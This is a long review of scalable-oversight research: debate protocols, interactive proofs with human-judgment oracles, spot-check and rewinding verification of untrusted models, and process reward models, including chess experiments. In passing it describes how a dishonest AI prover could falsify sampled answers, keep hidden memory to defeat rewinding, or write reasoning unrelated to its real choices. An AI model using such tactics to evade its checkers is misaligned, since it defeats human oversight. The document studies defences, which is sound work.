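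The first attempt to train models with this protocol failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on reading comprehension questions, using larger models in place of the human judge. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate from a model with 3 billion parameters, some subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

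Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and how models learn, and deny that it is simply a matter of scale. Their experiment can't really separate the two explanations, because a model that can't split a claim sensibly can't play this game under any incentives. They don't consider the theory refuted, and they did not test obfuscated arguments.

### Random questions in the right places

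*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the bets and probabilities with a simpler rule. Eve splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Adam then either shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round. At the end a person judges the subclaim that remains, and Eve wins if she was right about it.

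Suppose Eve claims that most of the 99 papers on a topic support some conclusion, and lists 66 that she says do. A majority is 50, so if her claim is false, at most 49 papers support the conclusion and at least 17 of the 66 are wrongly listed. Adam can then pick one of the 66 at random, without having read any of them, and his chance of picking a wrongly listed paper is at least 17 in 66, or about 26%.

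| Eve's argument | False subclaims needed to overturn it | Adam's chance of picking one | Sensitivity ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the conclusion | 17 of 66 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the conclusion | 1 of 50 | 2% | 50 |
| All 99 steps of a proof are correct | 1 of 99 | 1% | 99 |

In these examples, the sensitivity ρ is one divided by Adam's chance of success. Li and colleagues show that it is the same number as in the stability condition, and that it equals *fractional block sensitivity*, a quantity already known in complexity theory. For other kinds of argument, Adam finds the best probabilities for his random choice by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem.

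If every split has sensitivity at most ρ and the debate goes d levels deep, Adam catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. About ρᵈ log n repetitions make a missed lie very unlikely. For example, suppose Eve supports her claim with 99 subclaims and supports each of those the same way for two more levels, always with a two-thirds majority. The full argument has 970,299 claims at the bottom, but a person judges only one of them per debate. Since ρ is less than 4, Adam catches a lie with probability at least 1/64 in each debate and at least 99% over 293 debates.

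The new protocol handles the same kinds of argument as the estimator version but gives stronger guarantees, which hold for each question rather than on average over many questions. Honesty is also the best strategy for both debaters, whatever the opponent does. In the earlier protocol, Adam had to tailor his strategy to Eve's. Now he only needs to understand how her subclaims support the conclusion, so she gains nothing by knowing more about the subclaims than he does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training easier, but they report no experiments.

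They also prove that no other protocol can do much better if human judgment is a black box. If every split in Eve's argument has sensitivity at least ρ and the claims at the bottom are all separate questions, a checker that is right 90% of the time must consult the oracle at least 0.8 × ρᵈ times. This count includes both Adam's predictions of human judgments and the judge's questions. Doubly-efficient debate still needs only one human judgment for the 970,299 claims, but Adam must be able to evaluate all of them himself.

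Li and colleagues suggest two ways past this limit. A protocol might use what Adam knows about the subclaims, or it might assume something about how human judgment works. The proof of IP = PSPACE depends on the second kind of step, but they doubt that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment in the same way.

### Many supports and long chains

The stability condition favors conclusions that rest on many supports. The conclusion drawn from the 66 papers can survive 16 mistakes, and the bound on ρ holds even if the mistakes are related. But the bound concerns only whether most papers support the conclusion. If all 66 rely on the same faulty data, each may look sound to a careful reader, and the conclusion may still be false.

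Independent evidence would help with this. Brown-Cohen and Irving originally used it to construct stable arguments, but they acknowledged that the judge can't confirm independence by asking the oracle questions. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* examines how this limitation could undermine their construction.

A forced combination in chess has the opposite structure. Suppose White claims to have a forced mate that starts with ten checks, and Black has two legal replies to each. White has to win after both replies every time, so ρ is 2 at each of ten levels and ρᵈ is 1,024, which is also the number of lines in the combination. If only one line fails, an Adam who chooses replies at random finds it on average once in 1,024 debates. He would need about 4,700 debates to be 99% sure of catching the error, which is more work than playing out every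 line.

With 30 replies at each of five turns, ρᵈ is 30⁵, or 24.3 million, the same as the size of White's full winning strategy in the earlier table. Stability therefore doesn't reduce the work needed for claims of this kind.

The other forms of debate can still help, depending on what Adam can do. If he can see the refutation, he plays it and the judge watches a single line. If he can't see it but has time to check all 1,024 lines, he can find the one that fails and show it to the judge. A win 40 moves deep has far too many lines to check, so if Adam can't see the refutation, he has no good way to look for it.

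Eve could make her argument more stable by claiming less. She might say that White stands better because of an extra pawn, a safer king and more active rooks. This claim could still hold if she misjudged one detail, but it doesn't establish a forced mate, and a single good reply by Black might still refute the combination.

Mathematical proofs are chains of this kind too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims, so that software checks every link, and use prover-estimator debate for the other subclaims.

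## Checking a single untrusted AI system against sampled human judgments

Every form of debate needs a second AI system that can and will expose the first. According to *How to Avoid Debate*, both systems need the right incentives and the same abilities, and one has to argue for the truth. A debater may defend the truth only because doing so wins, so neither model has to be honest by nature. But if training fails, both may defend the same falsehood, and the judge hears no objection. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* adds that oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any model can be trusted.

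An interactive proof does not need a second, honest system, because its guarantee holds against every prover. But many tasks that people want to supervise involve human judgments or database lookups, and the proof that IP = PSPACE does not work for such tasks.

### Why one prover cannot prove everything

A result relativizes if it stays true when all parties can consult the same oracle, whichever oracle that is. The theorem that debate reaches PSPACE relativizes, because the judge only checks the debaters' statements and can ask a person questions as part of that check. IP = PSPACE does not relativize, because sum-check needs a formula that can also be evaluated at inputs other than 0 and 1, such as 3, and nobody has such a formula for human judgment.

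Suppose a prover claims that an oracle answers "no" to all 2¹⁰⁰ questions of 100 bits, and the verifier has time to ask a million of them. If the claim is true, an honest prover should be able to convince the verifier. But if one answer, chosen at random, is changed to "yes", a dishonest prover can send exactly the messages that the honest one would have sent. The verifier detects the change only if it asks that question, which has a probability of less than 10⁻²⁴. In a debate, the opponent would name the exception and the judge would check it with one question.

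In 1988 Fortnow and Sipser found an oracle for which some problems in coNP have no interactive proof. *Quantum Advantage has Few Complexity Implications* (2026) notes that the same is true of an oracle that answers at random. Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved in 2025 that, even if cheating provers have limited computing power, no efficient proof method works for every computation that consults a random oracle.

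Such results are weak evidence about problems that involve no oracle. Within two years, Fortnow himself helped find the sum-check protocol, which gives interactive proofs for every problem in coNP.

### Quantum computers and several provers

The newest impossibility result concerns BQP, the class of decision problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with a small probability of error. Without an oracle, every problem in BQP has an interactive proof, because BQP is contained in PSPACE. In *BQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize*, Bouland, Huang and colleagues (2026) constructed an oracle relative to which some BQP problems have no interactive proof.

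Their example is the Forrelation problem. The oracle holds two lists f and g, each with N = 2ⁿ entries that are +1 or −1. The question is whether the lists are random or related in a way that makes

N^(−3/2) · Σ (−1)^(i·j) fᵢ gⱼ

about 0.64 instead of about 0. The sum covers all pairs of positions, and i·j counts the binary digits in which both i and j have a 1. A quantum computer can tell the two cases apart with a few queries, because one quantum query can involve every entry at once. An ordinary verifier can read only polynomially many entries. Even with the best possible prover, its average probability of accepting is almost the same in both cases, with a difference that shrinks exponentially in n. *EQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize* (2026) extends the result to problems that a quantum computer can solve without any error.

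Several provers who can't communicate can do more than a single prover. In *A Relativizing MIP for BQP*, Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) proved that such provers can convince an ordinary verifier of the answer to any BQP problem, whatever the oracle. Together, the two papers give the first oracle that separates one prover from several. Fortnow recalls in Computational Complexity that he asked for such an oracle on page 40 of his 1989 thesis.

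Bouland and colleagues trace the difference to what each prover sees. A single prover knows all the earlier questions and can adapt its next answer to them. A prover that sees only part of the exchange must give the same answer whenever it sees the same part, so the verifier can catch inconsistencies.

### Does a useful result have to relativize?

Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall of the UK AI Security Institute argued in 2025 that an interactive proof result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety, because we can ask people questions but can't write a person down as a circuit. *How to Avoid Debate* quotes this requirement in support of its approach. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* gives the further reason that nobody knows what abilities future AI systems will have.

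Irving and Marshall call this a heuristic, and the disagreement is mostly about how far it extends. Sum-check works for proving that a company ran a particular model, because that proof involves no human judgment. Cryptography can also get around the barrier. Bouland and colleagues point to Urmila Mahadev's 2018 protocol, which lets an ordinary computer check a quantum one. The protocol doesn't relativize, and it relies on a certain mathematical problem being hard.

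A random oracle is also a pessimistic model of people, because they tend to give similar answers to similar questions. *How to Avoid Debate* leaves open whether a protocol could take advantage of a learnable oracle. The heuristic seems sensible for human judgment, but there is no reason to apply it to the parts of a task that a program can define exactly.

### Spot checks

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi keep the single prover and the oracle but restrict the computation. They call a computation *ε-robust* if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. The claim about 2¹⁰⁰ "no" answers is not robust, because changing one answer can make it false.

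If a computation is ε-robust, a prover can only produce a false output by giving false answers to more than a fraction ε of the queries. A verifier who checks k answers at random then misses all the false ones with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵏ. For ε = 1%, the verifier needs to check 299 answers to bring this bound below 5%.

| Share of answers that are false | Random checks needed to catch one with 95% probability |
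|---|---|
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed is roughly 3/ε and doesn't grow with the length of the computation. A person needs 299 checks whether the AI system predicted ten thousand human judgments or ten billion.

The verifier also has to make sure that the prover fixed its answers in advance and used them correctly. The simplest protocol in the paper works as follows:

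1. The prover runs the computation, lists every question to the oracle with its answer, and sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list.
2. The prover proves that the computation gives the claimed output if the answers in the list are right. This step doesn't consult the oracle, so existing methods work.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them and shows that they match the fingerprint, and the verifier puts the same questions to the oracle.

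A prover with too many false answers passes the last step with probability at most about 14%, and repeating the protocol reduces this further.

The definition of robustness also covers computations in which later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose the system falsely reports that people would reject a study, and so never asks about the study's results. This counts as one false answer, but it may change many of the later questions, and a robust computation must still give the same output.

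The fingerprint is secure only if the prover can't break the cryptography. Chen, Kalai and Xi also give protocols that hold against provers with unlimited computing power, but these require much more work from the verifier. The verifier's running time includes a term proportional to εℓD, where ℓ is the number of oracle questions and D is the number of layers in the circuit, so for a fixed ε it keeps growing with the computation.

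Another of their protocols needs no robustness and only one oracle question, but it requires an oracle that behaves like a low-degree polynomial. The prover encodes all its questions in one polynomial and all the answers in another, and the verifier compares them at a random point. Any database can be extended to such a polynomial if someone computes its values at the extra points, but no such extension is known for human judgment.

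*Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) considers oracles that sign their answers. A database could sign its entries, which would stop the prover from forging them. But if the oracle is human judgment, people would have to give and sign every answer, which is the work the verifier wanted to avoid.

### Restoring a model to a saved state

Someone who runs an AI model can save its state and restore it later. Ziyi Guan, Kalai, Ron Rothblum and Xi use this ability in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* to replace the cryptographic fingerprint. The model first writes out its whole computation internally, and the verifier saves the model's state. The verifier then asks what the model wrote at one position, restores the saved state, and asks about another position.

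In a single conversation, the model could invent an answer about position 5 and then adjust its answer about position 9 to fit. After a restore, it has no record of the question about position 5. Each answer can therefore depend only on the position asked about, as if the model had filled in a table of answers beforehand. The verifier never has to read the whole table. The paper proves that a model under these conditions is as powerful as several provers that can't communicate.

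The model writes its computation in an *error-correcting code*, which spreads every step over the whole string. Any two valid strings then differ in a large share of their positions, so a few random questions can expose a bad step wherever it is. Without the code, those questions would probably miss it, as in the trillion-line refutation with one bad line.

For each oracle query, the code can confirm that the model used the answer it wrote down, but not that a person would have given that answer. The verifier still has to sample those answers, which is why the theorem requires robustness.

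Suppose the computation is a circuit with S gates, n input bits and m output bits, and let N = S + n + m. Õ works like O but also ignores powers of log N.

| Cost | Bound |
|---|---|
| Preparation, once per circuit | Õ(N) |
| Verifier's time for each input | Õ(n + m + 1/ε) |
| Verifier's questions to the oracle | O(1/ε) |
| Honest prover's time | O(N) + Õ(1/ε) |
| Communication | Õ(1/ε), in O(log N) rounds |
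| Chance of accepting a false output | At most 1/3 |

For ε = 1%, one run samples 180 answers, and three independent runs reduce the chance of error to 1/27. The honest prover's work is proportional to the computation, which makes the method far more practical than the protocol in the general proof of IP = PSPACE.

Guan and colleagues also see an advantage in avoiding cryptography, because it rests on unproven assumptions that AI is bringing under increasing scrutiny. They cite the AI-discovered results against the exponential time hypothesis, though they describe these results as still under review. They also cite a preprint that, if the results hold, gives a subexponential algorithm for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm, a problem that must be hard for much of today's encryption to be secure.

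The guarantee fails if the model has any memory outside the saved state. A model that can write to a file or send messages to another copy could keep a record of earlier questions. The verifier would have to cut off every such channel or restore it along with the model. The saved state must also include the source of any random numbers the model uses. The theorem does not count the work of saving and restoring, but for a large model each restore means copying a lot of data.

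### Seventy-six questions about a digit

The first experiment in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* reuses the judge from the digit experiment on debate as its oracle. This judge is a network that predicts a digit from six pixels. The computation queries it on many random sets of six pixels from one image, checking each time whether they come from a particular digit, such as a 4, and outputs the majority answer.

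The researchers tested 50 images, each with up to 2²⁶ (about 67 million) sets of pixels, and kept the chance of accepting a false output below 2⁻⁴⁰ (about one in a trillion). These are the median results.

| Sets of pixels | Verifier's questions to the judge | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 times direct computation | 4,809 times |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46 times | 117 times |
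| 4.2 million | 76 | 1.17 times | 61 times |
| 67 million | 80 | 0.12 times | 59 times |

The number of questions barely changes because the robustness barely changes. For a typical image, about 30% of the answers could be wrong without affecting the majority. The verifier saves time only above about seven million sets. This comparison is unfavorable to the protocol because the researchers had computed the judge's answers in advance, so looking one up took almost no time. If each answer came from a person or a large model, the number of questions would matter far more than the rest of the verifier's work.

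This experiment tests the software more than it tests oversight. The researchers selected images with a clear majority answer, and they point out that the verifier could have estimated a simple majority without a prover by sampling about as many answers. A prover becomes useful when the computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and the computation in this experiment did neither.

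A second experiment measured how long it takes to prove an ordinary computation with no oracle, a large batch of calculations with the hash function BLAKE3. The rewindable prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast as Flock, a leading cryptographic system, and took 10.6 seconds instead of 19.8 on the largest batch. Some of the gain comes from a lower security setting. The experiment allowed a higher chance of error per attempt because a cheating prover gets only one attempt with a live verifier, whereas it can retry a cryptographic proof in private until a false one passes.

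### One person questioning one model

In these protocols the verifier is a program, and human answers define what is correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* instead makes a person the verifier and allows for human mistakes. The person questions a language model about a fixed claim, rejecting the claim as soon as a check fails and accepting it once enough checks have passed. If the rounds run out first, the person rejects the claim.

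The paper proves that the chance of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen limit, whatever the model outputs and even if the questions depend on its earlier answers. This requires upper bounds, for each round, on the chance that a false claim passes the check and the chance that the person carries out the check incorrectly. Asking for clarification may help the person choose the next check but doesn't count as evidence.

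For example, suppose a model claims that a conference schedule meets all 20 of its requirements, but one of them fails. Checking one requirement at random exposes the problem with probability 1/20. Even a person who makes no mistakes needs 59 independent random checks to catch it with 95% probability, so checking all 20 would be quicker. If five requirements fail, 11 random checks are enough.

Adding checks also makes a person more likely to reject a true claim by mistake. If the model always answers adequately and the person carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, the chance of accepting a correct schedule is guaranteed to be at least 80% after 11 checks but only 30% after 59.

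Breaking a task into small checks can still help. To test whether matrices A and B have the product C, a person can pick a random list r of 0s and 1s and compare A(Br) with Cr. A wrong product passes at most half the time, so it passes five such tests with probability at most 1/32. In the paper's example, five tests meet the targets for both kinds of error, but multiplying the matrices directly with the same total effort does not. The example relies on assumed, not measured, figures for mental effort.

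The simulations used a second language model in place of the person, on difficult exam questions. Answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the others for some pairs of models but not all. These results are weak evidence about people, and there is no known bound on how often a false answer to the exam questions passes a check. A person can use the theorem to work out how long to question a model, but only if they already know how much each question reveals.

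### Which reasoning survives a few wrong answers

A few errors often don't change a conclusion that rests on many separate judgments. Suppose a model labels each of 90,000 customer complaints, claims that most of them describe a safety problem, and proves that 60,000 of its labels say so. If the claim is false, the true number is at most 45,000, so at least one label in six is wrong, and checking 17 labels at random will probably catch an error. As with the 99 papers earlier, this works only if the claimed majority is clear.

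The review of caffeine studies from the previous section may also be robust, since dropping or misreading one small trial should hardly change the average. It is not robust if one very large trial dominates the result.

A chain of reasoning in which every step matters is not robust. Neither is the claim that a document contains no serious mistake, although *How to Avoid Debate* uses a legal contract that must meet this standard as its first example. If 299 random passages are fine, probably fewer than 1% of the passages are bad, but one bad clause could ruin the contract. Evidence that a company broke the law may also be on one page out of hundreds.

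Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest making such tasks robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This reduces the effect of random human mistakes but does little against a dishonest prover. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must be correct, and 15 people judge each step. The prover can then get one bad step accepted by falsifying eight of the 15,000 answers.

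| Judgments per step | False answers needed | Random checks for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 1,000 | 950 |
| 15 | 8 of 15,000 | About 4,700 |

The repetition makes the prover's job relatively easier, because the false answers are a smaller share of the total. A more sophisticated form of redundancy might avoid this, but the paper leaves open how to formalize one.

Majority votes also fail when people share the same mistake. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that human judgment is systematically flawed on tasks without clear criteria, and that AI systems with the same training may make correlated errors. Spot checks against human answers can't reveal a mistake that the people doing the checks would also make. Irving notes that the theory of debate assumes the full computation with human answers would give a safe result.

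Robustness resembles the stability condition in prover-estimator debate, but its absence has different consequences. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), debate returns no answer when stability fails, which makes the protocol less useful but not unsafe. With spot checks, an honest prover can always convince the verifier, but a dishonest one may also succeed if the computation is not robust. The verifier therefore needs to know in advance that the computation is robust. Chen, Kalai and Xi leave open which realistic oversight tasks meet this condition.

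## Grading language models' reasoning step by step

The protocols for questioning a single model need an exactly defined computation and a way to hold the model to its earlier answers. Developers who train language models to reason usually have neither. In process supervision, they use a grader to score each reasoning step. If the grader is a trained model, researchers call it a *process reward model*. The meaning of its scores depends on where its training labels come from.

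### Labels from people

In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared rewarding models for correct final answers with rewarding them for correct reasoning steps on grade-school math problems. Both methods led to about the same number of wrong answers, and rewarding final answers took less labeling. But sound reasoning required step labels, or a reward model that imitated them. At best, they lowered the error rate for final answers from 16.8% to 12.7%. Among solutions with the right answer, the share with faulty reasoning fell from 14.0% to 3.4%.

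A year later, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to harder problems, stopping at the first mistake in each solution. They trained a grader to estimate the probability that each step is correct, and scored a whole solution by multiplying these estimates. Twenty steps at 99% give a score of 82%, but if one step drops to 20%, the score falls to 17%. Choosing among 1,860 attempts per problem, this grader picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a grader trained on final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote.

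OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* also argues that this kind of training has a safety benefit, because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. The labelers could follow the steps in these problems, so their endorsement was some evidence that the steps were sound.

### Labels from continuations

Human labels are expensive, so most later graders learned from labels produced automatically. The usual method, which the Math-Shepherd system made popular, takes a solution up to a certain step and has a model, the *completer*, finish it several times. A program then counts how many attempts reach the known answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives the two common ways of turning this count into a label for the step. A soft label is the share of attempts that succeed. A hard label is 1 if at least one succeeds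 and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the question is whether 1649 is prime. It is not, since 1649 = 17 × 97. Here are four possible next steps, with made-up but plausible counts for a mediocre completer.

| Next step | True? | Right answers in 8 attempts | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1649 = 17 × 97 | Yes | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 1649 = 17 × 93 | No | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| No prime up to 13 divides 1649 | Yes | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
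| 17 does not divide 1649 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second step is false, because 17 × 93 is 1581, but every continuation still reaches the correct answer, that 1649 is not prime. The third step is true and useful, but this completer usually stops before trying 17 and answers "prime". A completer that always tried 17 would raise that label to 1 without any change in the step.

A chess engine's evaluation similarly estimates how the game will end from the current position, and it doesn't reflect earlier blunders that the opponent failed to punish. In the terms of *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection* (2025), the average over continuations estimates the *value* of a position for whoever plays on from there. A grandmaster may have a 95% chance of winning from a position where a beginner has a 40% chance. *SCAN* (2025) warns that a grader trained on such labels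 learns the completer's chance of success, which can differ a lot from the correctness of the step.

Small samples add more labeling errors. If a step is correct but the completer finishes the problem only 5% of the time, all eight attempts fail with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%, and the step gets a hard label of 0. Getting that probability below 5% would take 59 attempts. *GenPRM* (2025) therefore varies the number of attempts with the difficulty of the problem. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) argues for treating the label as a count, since two successes in eight don't show that the true rate is exactly 25%. Both approaches estimate the value better, but the 17 × 93 example would still pass.

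Other refinements have the same problem. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes OmegaPRM, which saves attempts by using binary search to find the first wrong step. The search goes wrong if the completer recovers from the mistake, as it does here. Another method, which *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) uses for comparison, rewards each step by the change in the chance of success. If a solver tries the primes up to 13 and then writes 1649 = 17 × 93, its chance of success rises from 25% to 100%, so the false step earns a large reward.

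Value is the right measure for a search but not for a derivation. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference by training graders of the same size on labels from three sources. It tested each grader on choosing among eight solutions and on finding the first error in a solution. The last two columns give results for the hardest set of problems.

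| Source of labels | Training examples | Accuracy choosing among eight | Score for finding errors | Errors located | Correct solutions approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 | 12.1% | 54.4% |
| A language model's judgment | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 | 22.3% | 95.4% |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 | 29.8% | 86.3% |

Of the three graders, the one trained on continuations was the best at picking answers and the worst at finding mistakes. The differences in the third column are small, though, and a plain majority vote did better than all three, at 66.2%. The grader trained on continuations also rejected almost half of the correct solutions to the hardest problems, while approving 91% of those to grade-school problems. One would expect this pattern if correct steps get bad labels whenever the completer can't finish the solution.

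Zhang and colleagues then kept only the examples for which the continuations and the language model agreed on where the error was. This removed about 60% of the data, and a grader trained on the rest found errors about as well as the one trained on all the language model's judgments.

### Harder proofs and newer graders

Most of those test problems have a single final answer. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses recent olympiad problems, most of them open-ended. Experts spent more than 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They marked a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, so a grader checking each step on its own could not have applied their standard. The share of correct solutions was much lower than the share of correct steps. More than half of Claude's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions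 were correct throughout.

The largest grader from Zhang and colleagues' project scored 78.3 at finding the first error on the older test but only 37.3 on the new one. GPT-5, prompted to do the same job, scored 69.7 on the new test. Weak graders mostly failed by approving nearly every step. GPT-4.1's two summary scores, for example, imply that it approved about 98% of the correct steps and caught 14% of the wrong ones.

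Those models are now more than a year old, but grading whole proofs was still hard in 2026. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted subtle errors in 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 US olympiad. They measured how closely models' grades, from 0 to 7, agreed with experts' grades, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Agreement between two experts was 0.76. Models given a reference solution and a marking scheme stayed below 0.70, and the best model without them reached 0.53.

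Ospanov and colleagues improved some of these results by having a model argue for each of the eight possible grades and then rate its own arguments. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement rose from 0.45 to 0.63, and its grades were no longer well over a point too high on average. The method needs a reference solution, which a grader of new research would not have.

Deciding only whether a proof passes is easier. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave three inexpensive models a reference proof and found that they matched human decisions in 80% to 87% of 1,000 cases. A judge that failed every proof would have matched 66%. In a smaller test, the cheapest judge did no worse than Claude Opus 4.7 at about a hundredth of the price, $0.0016 per proof. Of the proofs that all three judges passed, people had failed about one in seven. Nobody had trained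 the provers against these judges. Training would probably raise the error rate, as it did when Kenton and colleagues' model learned to impersonate a critic.

Translating each step into Lean shifts the errors toward rejecting correct proofs. *LeanSide* (2026), a system that does this for proofs in ordinary language, rarely passed a bad proof in its user studies. But of 56 fully correct proofs, it marked 11 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete. This is tolerable for a student, who can rewrite the step, but in training it would penalize sound arguments that are hard to formalize.

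### Checking what a model writes about a chess move

In chess, both a move and the reasons given for it can be checked independently. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) uses chess to test *verifiable process supervision*, which rewards a language model based on the move it chooses and each claim it makes in reaching that move.

Free-form reasoning is hard for a program to read, so the researchers first trained the models on 10,000 artificial analyses in a fixed format. Each analysis covers three candidate moves. For each move, it lists whether the move captures a piece, gives check or leads to mate, along with estimates of the advantage in pawns and the chance of winning, and a likely continuation. A program can then extract every claim using simple text patterns.

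The rules of chess determine whether claims about captures and checks are true. For other claims, the researchers used Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines. A claimed win rate earned full credit if it was within 0.1 percentage points of Stockfish's and none if it was off by more than 10. A separate reward depended on whether the model played the move to which it had given the highest win rate. During training, the weighting of the rewards shifted toward the kinds of claim the model was worst at.

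The test positions were tactical puzzles with 27 legal moves on average. The table compares models that had learned only the format, models then rewarded only for their moves, and models rewarded for both moves and claims.

| Model and training | Best move found | Average error in win rate | Continuation matches Stockfish | Plays its top-rated move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, format only | 21.2% | 31.0 points | 32.3% | 96.1% |
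| Qwen, moves rewarded | 53.4% | 45.2 points | 18.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen, moves and claims rewarded | 53.6% | 21.8 points | 37.6% | 97.8% |
| Llama, format only | 21.5% | 34.6 points | 34.1% | 97.8% |
| Llama, moves rewarded | 54.1% | 73.2 points | 33.0% | 31.2% |
| Llama, moves and claims rewarded | 54.5% | 28.6 points | 36.2% | 98.5% |

Rewarding only the moves more than doubled the models' accuracy but made their written analysis much worse. The Llama model contradicted its own win rates in more than two-thirds of positions. Rewarding the claims as well fixed the analysis without reducing accuracy.

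Some of the damage comes from omitted win rates, which the researchers scored as errors of 100 points. A smaller Qwen model found the best move 54.6% of the time, more often than any other model in the table, but its average error was 100 points, so it had evidently stopped giving win rates. The written analysis therefore can't have been what made its moves good.

The repaired analysis may also have no influence on the model's choice of move. A model could choose a move first, then write down a high win rate for it, and still pass the consistency check. Accurate claims show that the model can describe the position, but they don't show that it used the description to choose its move.

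A novice could check few of these claims. Anyone with a board can see which piece a move captures, and the Qwen model got this right in 61.5% of cases after the full training. But a novice who can't run Stockfish can't check a win rate of 87%. The predicted continuation would come closest to an argument, but it improved least, and even the best model's predicted moves mostly differed from Stockfish's.

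### Strong moves without reasons

The reward for good moves in this study came from a network that outputs no reasons for its evaluations. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, had Stockfish evaluate 15.3 billion moves from 10 million games and trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict those evaluations. To play, the network estimates a win percentage for each legal move and picks the move with the highest, without explicit search. In fast online games it reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs.

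Memorization can't explain this, because almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. The network evaluates moves well, but it outputs only a percentage for each one. Anyone who trusts that percentage must rely on the network's record, which amounts to grading it by outcomes.

Sometimes a short search can supply the missing argument. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained a network with only 25 million parameters on positions paired with their best moves. It found 84.6% of the right moves in puzzles with a mate in one, two or three. If Black has 30 replies each time, a mate in three takes at most 900 lines to prove, so a program can check the network's suggestion almost instantly. A search like this can't check a win 40 moves deep. Tang also found that a version trained on about 55,000 positions from engine games solved hardly any of these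 puzzles, so a network's good record may cover only one kind of position.

Researchers have since recovered parts of the reasoning inside such networks. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, another strong engine, without its search. In positions with a single clear line, a simple probe of the network's internal activity predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, so the network looks ahead in some sense. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and showed positions illustrating them to four grandmasters, who all then did better on new positions of the same kind.

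Neither result gives a novice a reason to accept a move. The line that the network predicts is only one of many. The grandmasters were already among the best players in the world, and they learned to find the moves from examples, much as the networks did.

### Should a grader reward only what it understands?

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, argues that if a grader rewards only the steps it can endorse, the system will stop making good moves whose reasons the grader can't see. The example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Supervisors who had to approve each step in advance would rule out such moves. Byrnes grants that long audits with AI assistance would reduce the loss, but doubts that they would eliminate it.

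Byrnes also thinks the auditor's task is harder than it looks. Suppose an AI system designing an airplane proposes to email the bolt supplier and ask how the factory tempers its steel. The auditor has to pick this useful proposal out of perhaps a million similar ones, without having done the design work that led to it. Byrnes suspects systems trained this way might achieve nothing significant. He is discussing Holden Karnofsky's version of the idea, in which the system may think privately for hours and the auditor sees only the proposed step. He also assumes future systems that learn by planning and trial and error, and concedes that his argument may not apply to language models.

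Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organization Ought argue for process supervision in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. They want to break long tasks into short ones that a person can understand and judge separately. Engineers similarly expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, although nobody had flown one before. For policy decisions or forecasts over decades, there may be no outcomes to train on, and where outcomes do exist, a capable system may learn to fake them. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that training the whole system on results can almost always do better on any single measure, and that machine learning has usually gone this way.

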